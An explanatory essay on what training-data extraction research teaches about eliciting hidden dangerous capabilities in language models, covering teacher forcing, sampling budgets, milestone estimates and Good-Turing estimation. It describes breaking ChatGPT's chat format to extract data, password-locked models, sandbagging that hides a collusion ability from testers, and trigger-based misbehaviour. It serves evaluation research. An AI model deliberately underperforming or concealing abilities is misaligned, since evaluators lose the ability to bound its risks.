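# What extracting memorized text teaches about finding hidden capabilities in language models

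## Stored text, hidden capabilities and the question of transfer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, memorize some of their training text. Researchers have spent years working out how to recover this text from a model, which they call extraction, mostly because of what it means for privacy and copyright. Other researchers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both groups regularly find that the model doesn't produce what they were looking for. This may mean that the model lacks the text or capability, or that the test failed to bring it out.

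Researchers can often tell whether a particular book was in a model's training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Meta had trained one of those models, Llama 3.1 70B, on the collection. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, this model generated a near-exact copy of the entire book, but the researchers could extract less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel in the same collection. Failure to extract a book is therefore poor evidence that it was missing from the training data. It also doesn't settle whether the model memorized the book, because the amount extracted can depend on the length of the prompt. With prompts of 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the researchers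 extracted about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B. With prompts of 800 tokens, they extracted nearly 80 percent.

A model that fails at a dangerous task may still be capable of it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Another team then gave the model better scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around it, and the figure rose to 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent with several. Nobody could have known from the first score how much the test had missed, whereas Cooper and his co-authors could tell how much text was missing from their results because they had the books to compare against.

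Extraction research might be useful to evaluators because it has a gap that people can measure. This extraction gap is the difference between the text a model has memorized and the text a given method gets out of it. Evaluators face an elicitation gap, the difference between a model's score under a given test and its score when better elicited, and they seldom know its size. How far the lessons of extraction research apply to evaluation depends on how alike a stored passage and a skill are.

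### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text one token at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary (32,000 tokens in the first Llama models) a probability of coming next. A decoding rule then selects one, and the process repeats with the longer text.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same continuation. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often improbable tokens come up. Near zero, sampling behaves almost like greedy decoding. Gwern Branwen's *GPT 3* (2020), a guide to prompting, recommends a low temperature for questions with a right answer, because a high one produces more completions to which the model assigns low probability. Many testers also restrict each draw to the 40 or so most probable tokens.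 Cooper and colleagues point out that a passage with even one token outside that set then can't appear, however many times the tester samples.

These choices matter because the generation probability of a passage, the chance that the model produces exactly that continuation in a single attempt, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model gives the correct token a 90 percent chance at each of 50 steps. Sampling will reproduce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts, while greedy decoding will reproduce it every time. If the correct token is only the second most likely at one step, greedy decoding will never produce the passage, but sampling still will, given enough attempts. Whether a tester finds the text therefore depends on the decoding rule and on the query budget, the number of attempts or amount of computing available to the tester.

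In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, which leaves it able to continue almost any document. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests, but it can also make stored text seem to vanish. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first prompted the ChatGPT model gpt-3.5-turbo in a straightforward way and found that 0.02 percent of its output tokens belonged to passages copied from a large collection of web text. For a presumably comparable OpenAI model that simply continues text, the share was at least 0.85 percent. The researchers then found a way to make the chat model abandon its conversational style, and it emitted training data about 150 times as often. Post-training had made the model reproduce the stored text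 less often without removing it.

### Who writes the prompt

Nasr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memorization by whether the tester has access to the training set. Suppose the training set contains a string *p* followed directly by a string *x*. The model *discoverably* memorizes *x* if it produces *x* when the tester prompts it with *p*. It *extractably* memorizes *x* if someone without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes it produce *x*.

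Under both definitions, a passage counts as memorized only if the model outputs it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly. For them, a passage is memorized, roughly, if the model gives it a higher probability than comparable text it wasn't trained on. They note that some memorized passages may not be reliably extractable with any prompt.

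Attackers can extract memorized text that the test for discoverable memorization misses. That test prompts a model with the true preceding text, and earlier researchers had treated its results as an upper limit, assuming no attacker could do better without that text. Nasr and colleagues checked this on GPT-Neo 6B, a model with public training data. Among the sequences they compared, 5,010 were discoverable. They then generated several hundred billion tokens from short, random snippets of Wikipedia and recovered 1,799 of the discoverable sequences, a little over a third, along with 618 others that the true preceding text had not brought out. Those 618 were about a quarter of everything the attack recovered from this set. The researchers suspect the test missed them, despite using the true preceding text, because it relied on greedy decoding and counted a sequence only if the most probable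 continuation matched it.

### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

For skills, the most useful vocabulary comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Their definitions are informal, and they know of no rigorous ones. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt. Models sometimes possess a capability that they don't exhibit under a given prompt. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, even though the models could give better ones.

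A reasonable prompt must not itself supply the ability being tested. If the task is to translate single French words into English, a tester may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. Extraction has the same problem in a cruder form. A capable model will repeat any passage that the tester includes in the prompt, so repeating it is not evidence that the model had memorized it.

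A capability is *hidden* from someone if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but that person doesn't know which prompt. The same capability may be hidden from an auditor but familiar to a hobbyist who stumbled on the right phrasing. Greenblatt and colleagues say this also makes it very hard to show that a model *lacks* a capability, because some hard-to-find prompt might still work. Branwen made the same point four years earlier in a heading, "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". One of his examples was a language test on which GPT-3 had scored below chance and then, with better prompts, above 70 percent.

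The definition covers abilities that someone could bring out by prompting or that a misaligned model could use, and deliberately excludes those that appear only after further training. Capability elicitation, however, the general name for bringing out a model's best performance, includes such training along with prompting, tools and extra computation. Greenblatt and colleagues study elicitation with models they trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. If anyone can download a model's weights, the risk also includes abilities that a little training would bring out.

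### From a test score to a bound on risk

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes it as widely accepted that tests give only a lower bound on capability. A model that breaks into a practice system can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the test was poor. Developers and regulators still need an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart observe that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often assume that if a model doesn't show a capability in testing, it probably can't cause harm with it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls this an inability argument and notes that it usually relies on capability evaluations. Some inability arguments don't need them, since GPT-2's design and training data are enough to establish that it can't process audio. The European Union's Code of Practice creates a similar need for an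 upper bound. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign it must judge whether the risks are acceptable, with safety margins, before they continue development or deployment.

A lower bound on a model's capability can serve as an upper bound only if we assume that whoever or whatever might cause the harm will do no better than the tester did. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* builds this assumption into its definition of a capability evaluation, which must produce a number that the model's score on some risk measure will not exceed in a particular deployment. The developer chooses the measure, such as the number of security holes a model plants in company code, and constructs a test task that resembles the real one. The developer then tries to get the highest performance on the test task, a step called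 elicitation, and extrapolates from the result to the deployment.

Redwood Research distinguishes two bounds that elicitation may seek. *Human-bounding* elicitation estimates what people could get out of the model by prompting it, modifying it or building tools around it. A team of testers stands in for the attackers, so the argument depends on how the two groups compare in labor and skill. A hundred full-time contractors plausibly outmatch all the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try, but not the whole research community that a developer faces after releasing a model's weights. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the team can at least rerun its tests as outside methods improve. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle, but doubt that evaluators could match the resources of a nation-state. They also warn that any advantage from privileged access lasts only until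 somebody steals the weights.

*Generalization-bounding* elicitation is meant to bound what the model might do on its own if something in deployment triggers dangerous behavior that testing did not. The developer has to build a stand-in for the model that behaves as badly as the model plausibly could. Putting in more effort than attackers would is not enough, because the danger can arise without an attacker. Barnett and Thiergart consider this much harder than bounding misuse, since a misaligned system might use abilities that no human tester discovered.

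Extractable memorization closely resembles the human bound, because both concern what an outsider can get with limited knowledge and a limited budget. The second bound has no such counterpart. Nasr and colleagues gave nine open models random prompts that targeted no particular passage, and found that memorized text made up between about 0.2 and 1.4 percent of the output. These rates do not measure the second bound, because a model that chooses when to act would not do so at random.

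### Where text and skill differ

When testing for a memorized passage, the tester knows which tokens to look for and can calculate how likely the model is to produce them. A hacking task may have hundreds of solutions, and the tester may know none of them. Even with text, an exact-match test can miss a passage that the model can nearly reproduce. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Llama 2 70B had zero probability of producing the exact wording but a probability of 0.863 of producing something within five token edits of it. Edit distance doesn't help with skills, because two working programs can have almost nothing in common. A human solution also isn't always a good guide to the model's best one. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI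 agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did.

Memorized text is also easier to check than a hidden skill. Nasr and colleagues counted an extraction when 50 consecutive tokens appeared verbatim in the training data. They chose that length after finding that newly written news articles, quotations aside, shared runs of no more than 25 tokens with older text. A computer can apply that rule to billions of tokens. An earlier attack on GPT-2 had confirmed only about 600 memorized sequences, which people had looked up by hand. The same style of attack with automatic matching found hundreds of thousands or millions of distinct 50-token strings in each open model. The old prompts had mostly been good enough, but the count had been limited by the difficulty of recognizing memorized text. Testing for a skill requires a grader, whose errors can be harder to notice.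 *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites evidence that a benchmark score can change when only the judge changes, and that AI judges favor candidates whose mistakes resemble their own. A human grader may also fail to recognize an answer better than any human would give.

Testing whether a model has memorized a novel is unlikely to teach it the novel by accident. When Cooper and colleagues ran their book experiments on a novel published after Llama 3.1's training, prompts of up to 800 tokens of the true text didn't help. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no 50-token continuation reached a probability of even one in a quadrillion. Testing for a skill can teach it, because training on examples of a task may create the ability rather than reveal it, and a model can also pick up missing pieces from the prompt. Redwood Research suggests that even GPT-2 could be trained to misbehave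 whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. A developer can reduce the risk of teaching the tested skill by training on different tasks from those in the test, but this has a drawback if the model is holding back.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, has no real parallel in stored text. Post-training may discourage a chatbot from reciting memorized text in general, but a capable model that recognized a test could fail only on selected tasks. Redwood Research sees a dilemma for such a model: if it underperforms on many tasks, ordinary training will tend to remove the habit, and if it underperforms on a few, the odd scores may stand out. However, people can notice an odd score only if they know what score to expect. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model to do its best on five and tests it on the other five, one of which requires colluding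 with other AI systems. A low score on that task could mean that the model can't collude, or that collusion was the one ability it concealed.

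## Computing the probability of a known answer without sampling it

A tester who already knows which text to look for doesn't have to wait for the model to produce it. The tester can feed the model the prompt followed by the known text, and look up the probability that the model assigned to each token of that text. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It takes a single pass through the model, because a language model computes next-token probabilities for every position in its input at once. For a passage of three tokens, the generation probability is

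p = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × P(x₃ | prompt, x₁, x₂)

and each further token adds a factor. In practice, researchers add up the logarithms of these factors, since multiplying many small numbers on a computer loses precision. They also adjust the factors to the decoding rule. If the tester samples from the 40 most probable tokens, for instance, they set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the remaining 40 so that they add up to one.

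The result is exact, but only for one model, one prompt and one decoding rule. Cooper and colleagues note that teacher forcing takes less time than greedy decoding, which generates the passage token by token. Teacher forcing requires access to the model's token probabilities, which developers have but chatbot users usually don't.

### Why greedy decoding misses likely passages

Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, doesn't always produce the most probable passage. Suppose a model gives one opening word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. The most probable continuation has a probability of 0.3 after the first word and 0.9 after the second. Greedy decoding picks the first word and produces a passage with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, although the passage that starts with the second word has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

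*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from real training data. The researchers prompted Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data, with the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compared its output with the next 50. Given the correct text before it, each of those next 50 tokens was the model's top choice except the 37th, which was its second choice. Greedy decoding therefore took a different token there and diverged from the passage, so the standard test would have recorded a failure. Yet when sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole passage in a single attempt, which was higher than the probability of the text that greedy decoding produced.

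### From one attempt to many

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues base a new definition of extraction on this formula. A passage is *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if n attempts, each prompted with the true preceding text, will produce it at least once with a probability of at least p. The p in that name is the confidence the tester wants, not the chance of success in one attempt. Calling the confidence c to keep the two apart, the number of attempts needed is

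n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For the passage with a 16.2 percent chance, the first success takes about 6 attempts on average (1/0.162). But at least one of six attempts succeeds only about 65 percent of the time. For 95 percent confidence, the tester needs 17 attempts, since the formula log(0.05)/log(0.838) gives just under 17.

If a model has a 0.01 percent chance of producing the passage on each attempt, the first success takes 10,000 attempts on average, and a tester needs 29,956 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who stops after 100 attempts has a 1 percent chance of having seen it. A thousand failures would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only probabilities above about 0.3 percent. Teacher forcing computes the exact probability in one pass, whether it is 16.2 percent or 0.01 percent. Hayes and colleagues checked the method by sampling 1,000 continuations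 for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B, and the observed frequencies matched the formula.

Rare successes matter most when the person making the attempts can recognize one. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a credit card number. A thief can verify the number by other means, so one correct output among many wrong ones is enough. The same is true of much hacking, because an attacker can test whether an exploit works. Evaluators count successes this way when they report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

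### Larger models and repeated text

Hayes and colleagues measured how much greedy decoding misses on 10,000 passages from the Enron corporate emails in Pythia's training data. The maximum rate below is the share of passages that sampling could produce given unlimited attempts.

| Model | Greedy rate | Maximum rate under sampling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.76% | 5.27% | 4.51 |
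| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% | 7.74 |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% | 13.00 |

The gap between the maximum and greedy rates grows with model size in percentage points, but not as a ratio. The maximum is about seven times the greedy rate for the two smaller models and about five times for the largest. Sampling also overtakes the greedy rate in fewer attempts with larger models. At 90 percent confidence, it takes about 150 attempts with Pythia 1B and about 40 with Pythia 12B. In a test on Pythia 2.8B, the gap was also wider for phone numbers that appeared more often in the training data.

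The maximum rate overstates memorization because it counts every passage with a probability above zero, including some that a model could produce without having seen them. Cooper and colleagues, who replicated these measurements, call it a very loose upper bound. To check how often a model produces unseen text, Hayes and colleagues ran the same procedure on spam emails from outside the training data. With 500,000 attempts and 90 percent confidence, Pythia 2.8B would produce 0.3 percent of the unseen emails and 4.4 percent of the Enron passages. Most of what the method found at that setting was therefore memorized text, which still amounted to more than three times the greedy rate.

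Greedy decoding can also overstate what users are likely to see, since it always reproduces some passages that sampling rarely does. With Pythia 2.8B, sampling needs more than 17 attempts per passage to match the greedy rate, even if a passage counts as extracted when it has just a 50 percent chance of appearing at least once in those attempts.

A greedy test can rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size, but GPT-Neo's rate was higher at any given confidence and number of attempts. Likewise, a capability comparison based on one deterministic answer per question may not hold for people who can try several times.

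### Averages and individual books

Cooper and colleagues used teacher forcing to map memorization across whole books. They took a window of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and computed the probability of the other 50. They repeated this every ten characters, which produced about 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, which for 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token. To validate this threshold, they tried the method on books that a model had not trained on. Only widely copied text, such as famous quotations and copyright notices, passed. They left setting the threshold more precisely, and perhaps lower, to later work.

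Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of only about 0.6 percent on random passages from Books3, but it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages that the model had at least a 1 percent chance of reproducing covered 91 percent of *Harry Potter*, and those with at least a 50 percent chance covered 43 percent. For the older Llama 1 65B, the figures were 25 and 4 percent. For Pythia 12B, which was also trained on Books3, coverage was only 0.4 percent at the 1 percent threshold.

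A model can therefore have memorized nearly all of one item in a collection even if the average across the collection is low. Averages on a benchmark of dangerous tasks can mislead in the same way, since a model that fails nearly all of the tasks may still do one reliably. Evaluators should look at the results for individual tasks, particularly if success at a single one would be enough to cause harm.

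High probabilities for short passages don't by themselves show that a model can produce a long text, because each measurement starts from the true text, so earlier errors don't carry over. To regenerate *Harry Potter* from its first few words, Cooper and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial continuations at each step (eight, in this case). Llama 3.1 70B tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their program inserted the next chapter heading whenever it did. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the inserted headings, a tester might have concluded that the model could recite only one chapter.

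### Counting near-copies

Teacher forcing scores one exact wording, so it doesn't count a copy that differs by a comma. Scoring every near-copy separately is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Sampling can estimate the chance of generating any near-copy, but if that chance is 0.1 percent, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples.

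*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* describes a method that needs less computation, roughly as much as drawing 20 samples. The search keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens. At the last step it returns up to 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities. The researchers add up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the original. This sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of generating a near-copy, because including any the search missed could only raise it.

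The search finds most of the passages that matter because memorized text consists mostly of the model's top-ranked tokens. A token that isn't ranked first has a probability of at most one half, so a passage with ten such tokens has a probability of at most (1/2)¹⁰, slightly less than 0.1 percent. A 50-token passage above the 0.1 percent threshold can therefore contain at most nine of them, and a search that follows only the most probable continuations is likely to find it.

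For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14 percent chance of producing the exact wording and at least a 72 percent chance of producing a version within five edits of it. On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, another open model, greedy decoding found 0.61 percent with exact matching and 1.62 percent with near-matching. The probabilistic methods found 1.42 percent with exact matching and 2.57 percent with near-matching. On Wikipedia text written after the model's training, the rates stayed close to zero.

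Exact matching missed more extractable passages in larger models. In *The Great Gatsby*, near-matching added 76 passages for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. About 80 percent of the 1,606 had no chance of appearing in the exact wording, often because of a difference as small as the spacing around a dash. An evaluator who scores answers by exact match may likewise record a total failure when an answer differs only in formatting.

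### Scoring a reference answer

On a task with several correct answers, a model's chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Scoring a reference solution gives only one term of that sum, so it sets a lower bound that can be far below the model's chance of success. Suppose the reference is a working program of 1,000 tokens and the model gives each token a 90 percent chance. The probability of generating that exact program is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁶, but the model might still write a working program on every attempt. The beam search for near-copies doesn't help here, because it relies on the probability being concentrated around one known text.

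In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind nevertheless used this kind of score as a last resort. They computed the probability of a human-written solution for tasks where their other methods had produced no estimate. A high probability would be informative, but a low one could mean either that the model can't do the task or that it would do it differently.

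In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) considered three ways to measure how likely Anthropic's Claude models were to reveal how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The first is the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute but may not reflect the real chance that the model gives useful instructions. The second is the probability of only the key word in that sentence, given everything before it. This also takes a single pass and comes out higher, but it assumes an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer. The third, sampling many answers and checking each for the key word, comes closest to the real risk but takes the most computation.

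The researchers mostly used the two measures that need little compute, because they mainly wanted to forecast. They took the ten questions with the highest probabilities in a small test and extrapolated to the most dangerous question in a much larger set. When they went from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. This is good evidence that the highest probability of a fixed output grows predictably with the number of questions, but weaker evidence about the chance of getting useful instructions in any wording.

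### Tasks with one right answer

Teacher forcing works best when the reference answer is nearly the only correct one. The clearest case is a fixed secret, such as a password or a string that researchers planted in the training data. Hayes and colleagues describe an earlier method for planted strings, which ranks the planted string among other candidates by the probability the model assigns to each. The rank is the number of guesses an attacker would need. A string that was not in the training data should rank no higher than chance, so it can serve as a control.

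The technique also works for short factual answers if the tester adds up the probabilities of the few acceptable phrasings. In multiple choice, the tester can compare the probabilities of the option letters. A high probability is weaker evidence in these cases than it is for a long passage. A model without the relevant knowledge will still give the right letter about a 25 percent probability when there are four options, but it would not give a 50-token passage that probability by chance. The tester therefore needs many questions, or matched controls, to distinguish knowledge from chance.

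Models that reason before they answer complicate even these simple cases. The right answer may have a low probability directly after the question but a probability close to 1 after a page of reasoning, and there is no single correct page of reasoning to score. A tester can instead sample several reasoning passages, use teacher forcing to score the answer after each one, and average the resulting probabilities. This is more precise than sampling the answers too, but it takes more than one pass and will miss a line of reasoning that the model rarely follows.

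### Breaking a long task into steps

Teacher forcing is poorly suited to long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions with software tools. A successful run may contain thousands of tokens, much of the text comes from the tools, and two successful runs may have hardly any text in common. Phuong and colleagues proposed two other ways to estimate small success rates on such tasks. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024).

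The *milestone* method divides a task into stages that the agent has to complete in order. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each stage, as though it had completed the earlier ones, and record how often it passes. Multiplying the pass rates gives an estimate for the whole task:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁)

This method multiplies probabilities as teacher forcing does, but across stages instead of tokens, and each probability is estimated by sampling. It makes rare successes easier to measure. If an agent passes each of two stages one time in ten, a hundred full runs will produce one success on average, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that they will produce none. A hundred runs of each stage will produce about ten passes per stage.

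Højmark and colleagues compared the estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks, most of which they gave to GPT-4o, with 100 full runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent completed every milestone in order, the true rate fell within the method's 97.5 percent confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. When they judged runs only by the final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten, and the method consistently underestimated the agent, because successful agents don't always go through the prescribed stages. The researchers had chosen highly sequential tasks, which favor the method, so the bias is probably worse for open-ended work such as debugging a large program. Using a reference solution also misses other ways to succeed, although a list of milestones allows far more variation than a fixed text.

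The second method, *expert best-of-N*, is for tasks where milestones don't produce an estimate. At each step the model proposes N possible actions, testers sort them by the probability the model gives them, and a human expert picks the first that would make progress. Picking the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), or 1/12 for the third action.

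Even an action in first place contributes a factor of only 1/2, however easy the step, so an agent that completes ten trivial steps without real help receives an estimate of 1 in 1,024. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, this method underestimated the true success rate on every task, and its estimates correlated little with the true rates. It may still be useful for finding out whether a model can do a task with some guidance, but using it to estimate risk would make a model look safer than it is.

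Milestones can produce low upper bounds from very few runs. Phuong and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra the four-milestone task "Implement paper", and both models failed all ten runs at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) report that the resulting upper bound on the chance of completing the task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700. Without milestones, supporting such a bound would have taken nearly 10,000 failed full runs.

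How reassuring this is depends on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same forty failures to calculate how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1 percent. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the failures support the 1 percent limit for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the failures support that limit for up to 10 attempts. An agent that saves its work to disk is closer to the second case.

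All these figures depend on the assumptions that the agent can't reach the goal by another route, that the prepared starting points are no harder than those the agent would reach by itself, and that no hidden factor makes attempts succeed or fail together. The last assumption is especially doubtful for hidden capabilities. If the prompt or the tools were unsuitable, all forty runs may have failed for that one reason, and a better setup could improve the agent's chances at all four milestones at once. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-milestone task in which one hidden factor, present with probability r, decides every attempt. Multiplying the pass rates gives r², but the agent completes the task with probability r. If r were 1 percent, the calculation would understate the risk by a factor of 100.

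## What large numbers of attempts reveal

Testers who don't know what a model has stored, or can't see its token probabilities, have to let it generate text and check the results. They can miss memorized text because the model never produced it in the attempts they made, or because nobody recognized it when it appeared. In extraction research, failing to recognize it turned out to be the bigger problem.

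### A billion tokens from each model

By 2023, researchers had two different figures for how much training text could be extracted from a language model. The 2021 attack on GPT-2 confirmed about 600 memorized passages, roughly 0.00001 percent of the model's training data. Tests that prompted models with the text preceding a passage in the training data suggested that models had memorized about 1 percent. Nasr and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap. Attackers who lacked the training data might have been using much weaker prompts, or their prompts might have worked but they couldn't tell that the output was training data.

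The researchers repeated the 2021 attack on nine models with public training data. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from 100 million bytes of Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from each. They used the training data only to check the models' output. To do this, they built a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A computer can find a string in it by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

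The output contained between 365,000 (GPT-Neo 1.3B) and 2.9 million (RedPajama 7B) distinct memorized strings of 50 tokens. The researchers also generated a billion tokens from GPT-2. Because GPT-2's training data isn't public, they compared the output with nine terabytes of web text and found about 166,000 matching strings. This fits the second explanation, though the count isn't directly comparable with the 600 passages from 2021, because one copied passage of 100 tokens contains 51 different 50-token strings.

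The researchers' full comparison for GPT-Neo 6B, based on several hundred billion tokens, also counts the passages that random prompts missed:

| | Completed from the true preceding text | Not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted with random prompts | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extracted | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Even hundreds of billions of tokens of untargeted output missed almost two thirds of the text that well-chosen prompts would have produced in one attempt each. A large untargeted search is a poor substitute for well-chosen prompts, in evaluations as well as in extraction.

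### Small budgets can favor the wrong model

The rate at which a model first emits memorized text is a poor guide to the total it can emit. In the first billion tokens that Nasr and colleagues generated from each model, Pythia 1.4B produced about 811,000 distinct memorized strings and the larger GPT-Neo 6B about 591,000. Pythia emitted memorized text about twice as often, but it had less to emit and increasingly repeated itself as generation continued. GPT-Neo overtook it and eventually yielded more than 30 million distinct strings.

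The ranking of models in a safety test can also change with the number of answers sampled. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around their safeguards. With one greedy answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. With repeated sampling, Llama looked safer than Qwen up to about 1,000 answers per request, and then the order reversed. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests and Qwen to 64 percent.

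The exact percentages depend on the AI judge that labeled the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, sampling 10,000 answers per request will produce at least one false alarm for about 63 percent of requests, even if the model always refuses. A match of 50 tokens almost never occurs by chance, so extraction researchers can make billions of attempts without this problem. Evaluators who sample on this scale need to measure their judge's error rate on matched controls, such as answers from a model that can't do the task.

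### When a different prompt matters more than more attempts

Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 distinct training passages from GPT-3.5 with $200 worth of queries. They did this by breaking the model's chat format, which raised the share of memorized text in its output about 150-fold. The longest passage was over 4,000 characters.

The researchers then ran the standard test on the 1,000 longest memorized passages the chat model had emitted. They supplied all but the last 50 tokens of each and asked for the rest. The chat model completed 3.5 percent of them exactly and came close on another 4 percent. A sibling model with less conversational training completed 75 percent. An auditor using this test on the chat model would have concluded that it hadn't memorized most of these passages, even though it had already produced them.

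Nasr and colleagues argue that auditors need access to the model as it was before post-training. This is good advice for memorized text, since post-training hides passages from pretraining but doesn't add to them. It is less reliable for skills, because post-training can teach a model to use tools or work through a long problem. An evaluator should therefore test both the earlier version and the finished one.

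Recognizing memorized text also remained a problem. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the chat model's outputs, they found 150 of them. Automatic matching against their nine terabytes of text had found only 70.

### Estimating what has not appeared yet

If a model is still producing new passages when the money runs out, researchers may want to know how many are left. A method for this comes from wartime codebreaking. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next item will be new is the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once:

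P(next item is new) ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of items drawn and n₁ is the number that occurred once. The formula works because an item removed from the sample at random has no copy among the remaining items only if it occurred once, and the chance of picking such an item is n₁/N.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) bounds the estimate's error for any probability distribution. With 95 percent confidence, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the true value after 10,000 draws, and within half a point after a million.

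Estimating the total number of unseen items is much harder than estimating the chance that the next draw is new. Suppose that 10 percent of a model's output comes from rare passages, all equally likely. After 10,000 draws, about 1,000 of these passages will have appeared, nearly all of them only once. This is true whether there are a million such passages or a billion, so the sample can't be used to distinguish the two cases. The chance that the next draw is new is about 10 percent in both, but the totals differ by a factor of a thousand.

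Nasr and colleagues used simulation to estimate the total number of extractable memorized strings. They repeatedly drew the next string according to the Good-Turing probabilities and updated the counts. With too little data, the estimate was consistently too low. The first billion tokens from GPT-Neo 6B gave an estimate of 3.6 million strings, roughly a tenth of what they later extracted, and the estimate settled only after about 500 million extracted examples. For ChatGPT, the estimate was 1.5 million strings, but over 93 percent of the extracted strings had appeared only once, a sign that most were still unseen. The researchers distrusted that estimate and, by comparison with GPT-Neo's curve, put the total nearer to hundreds of millions.

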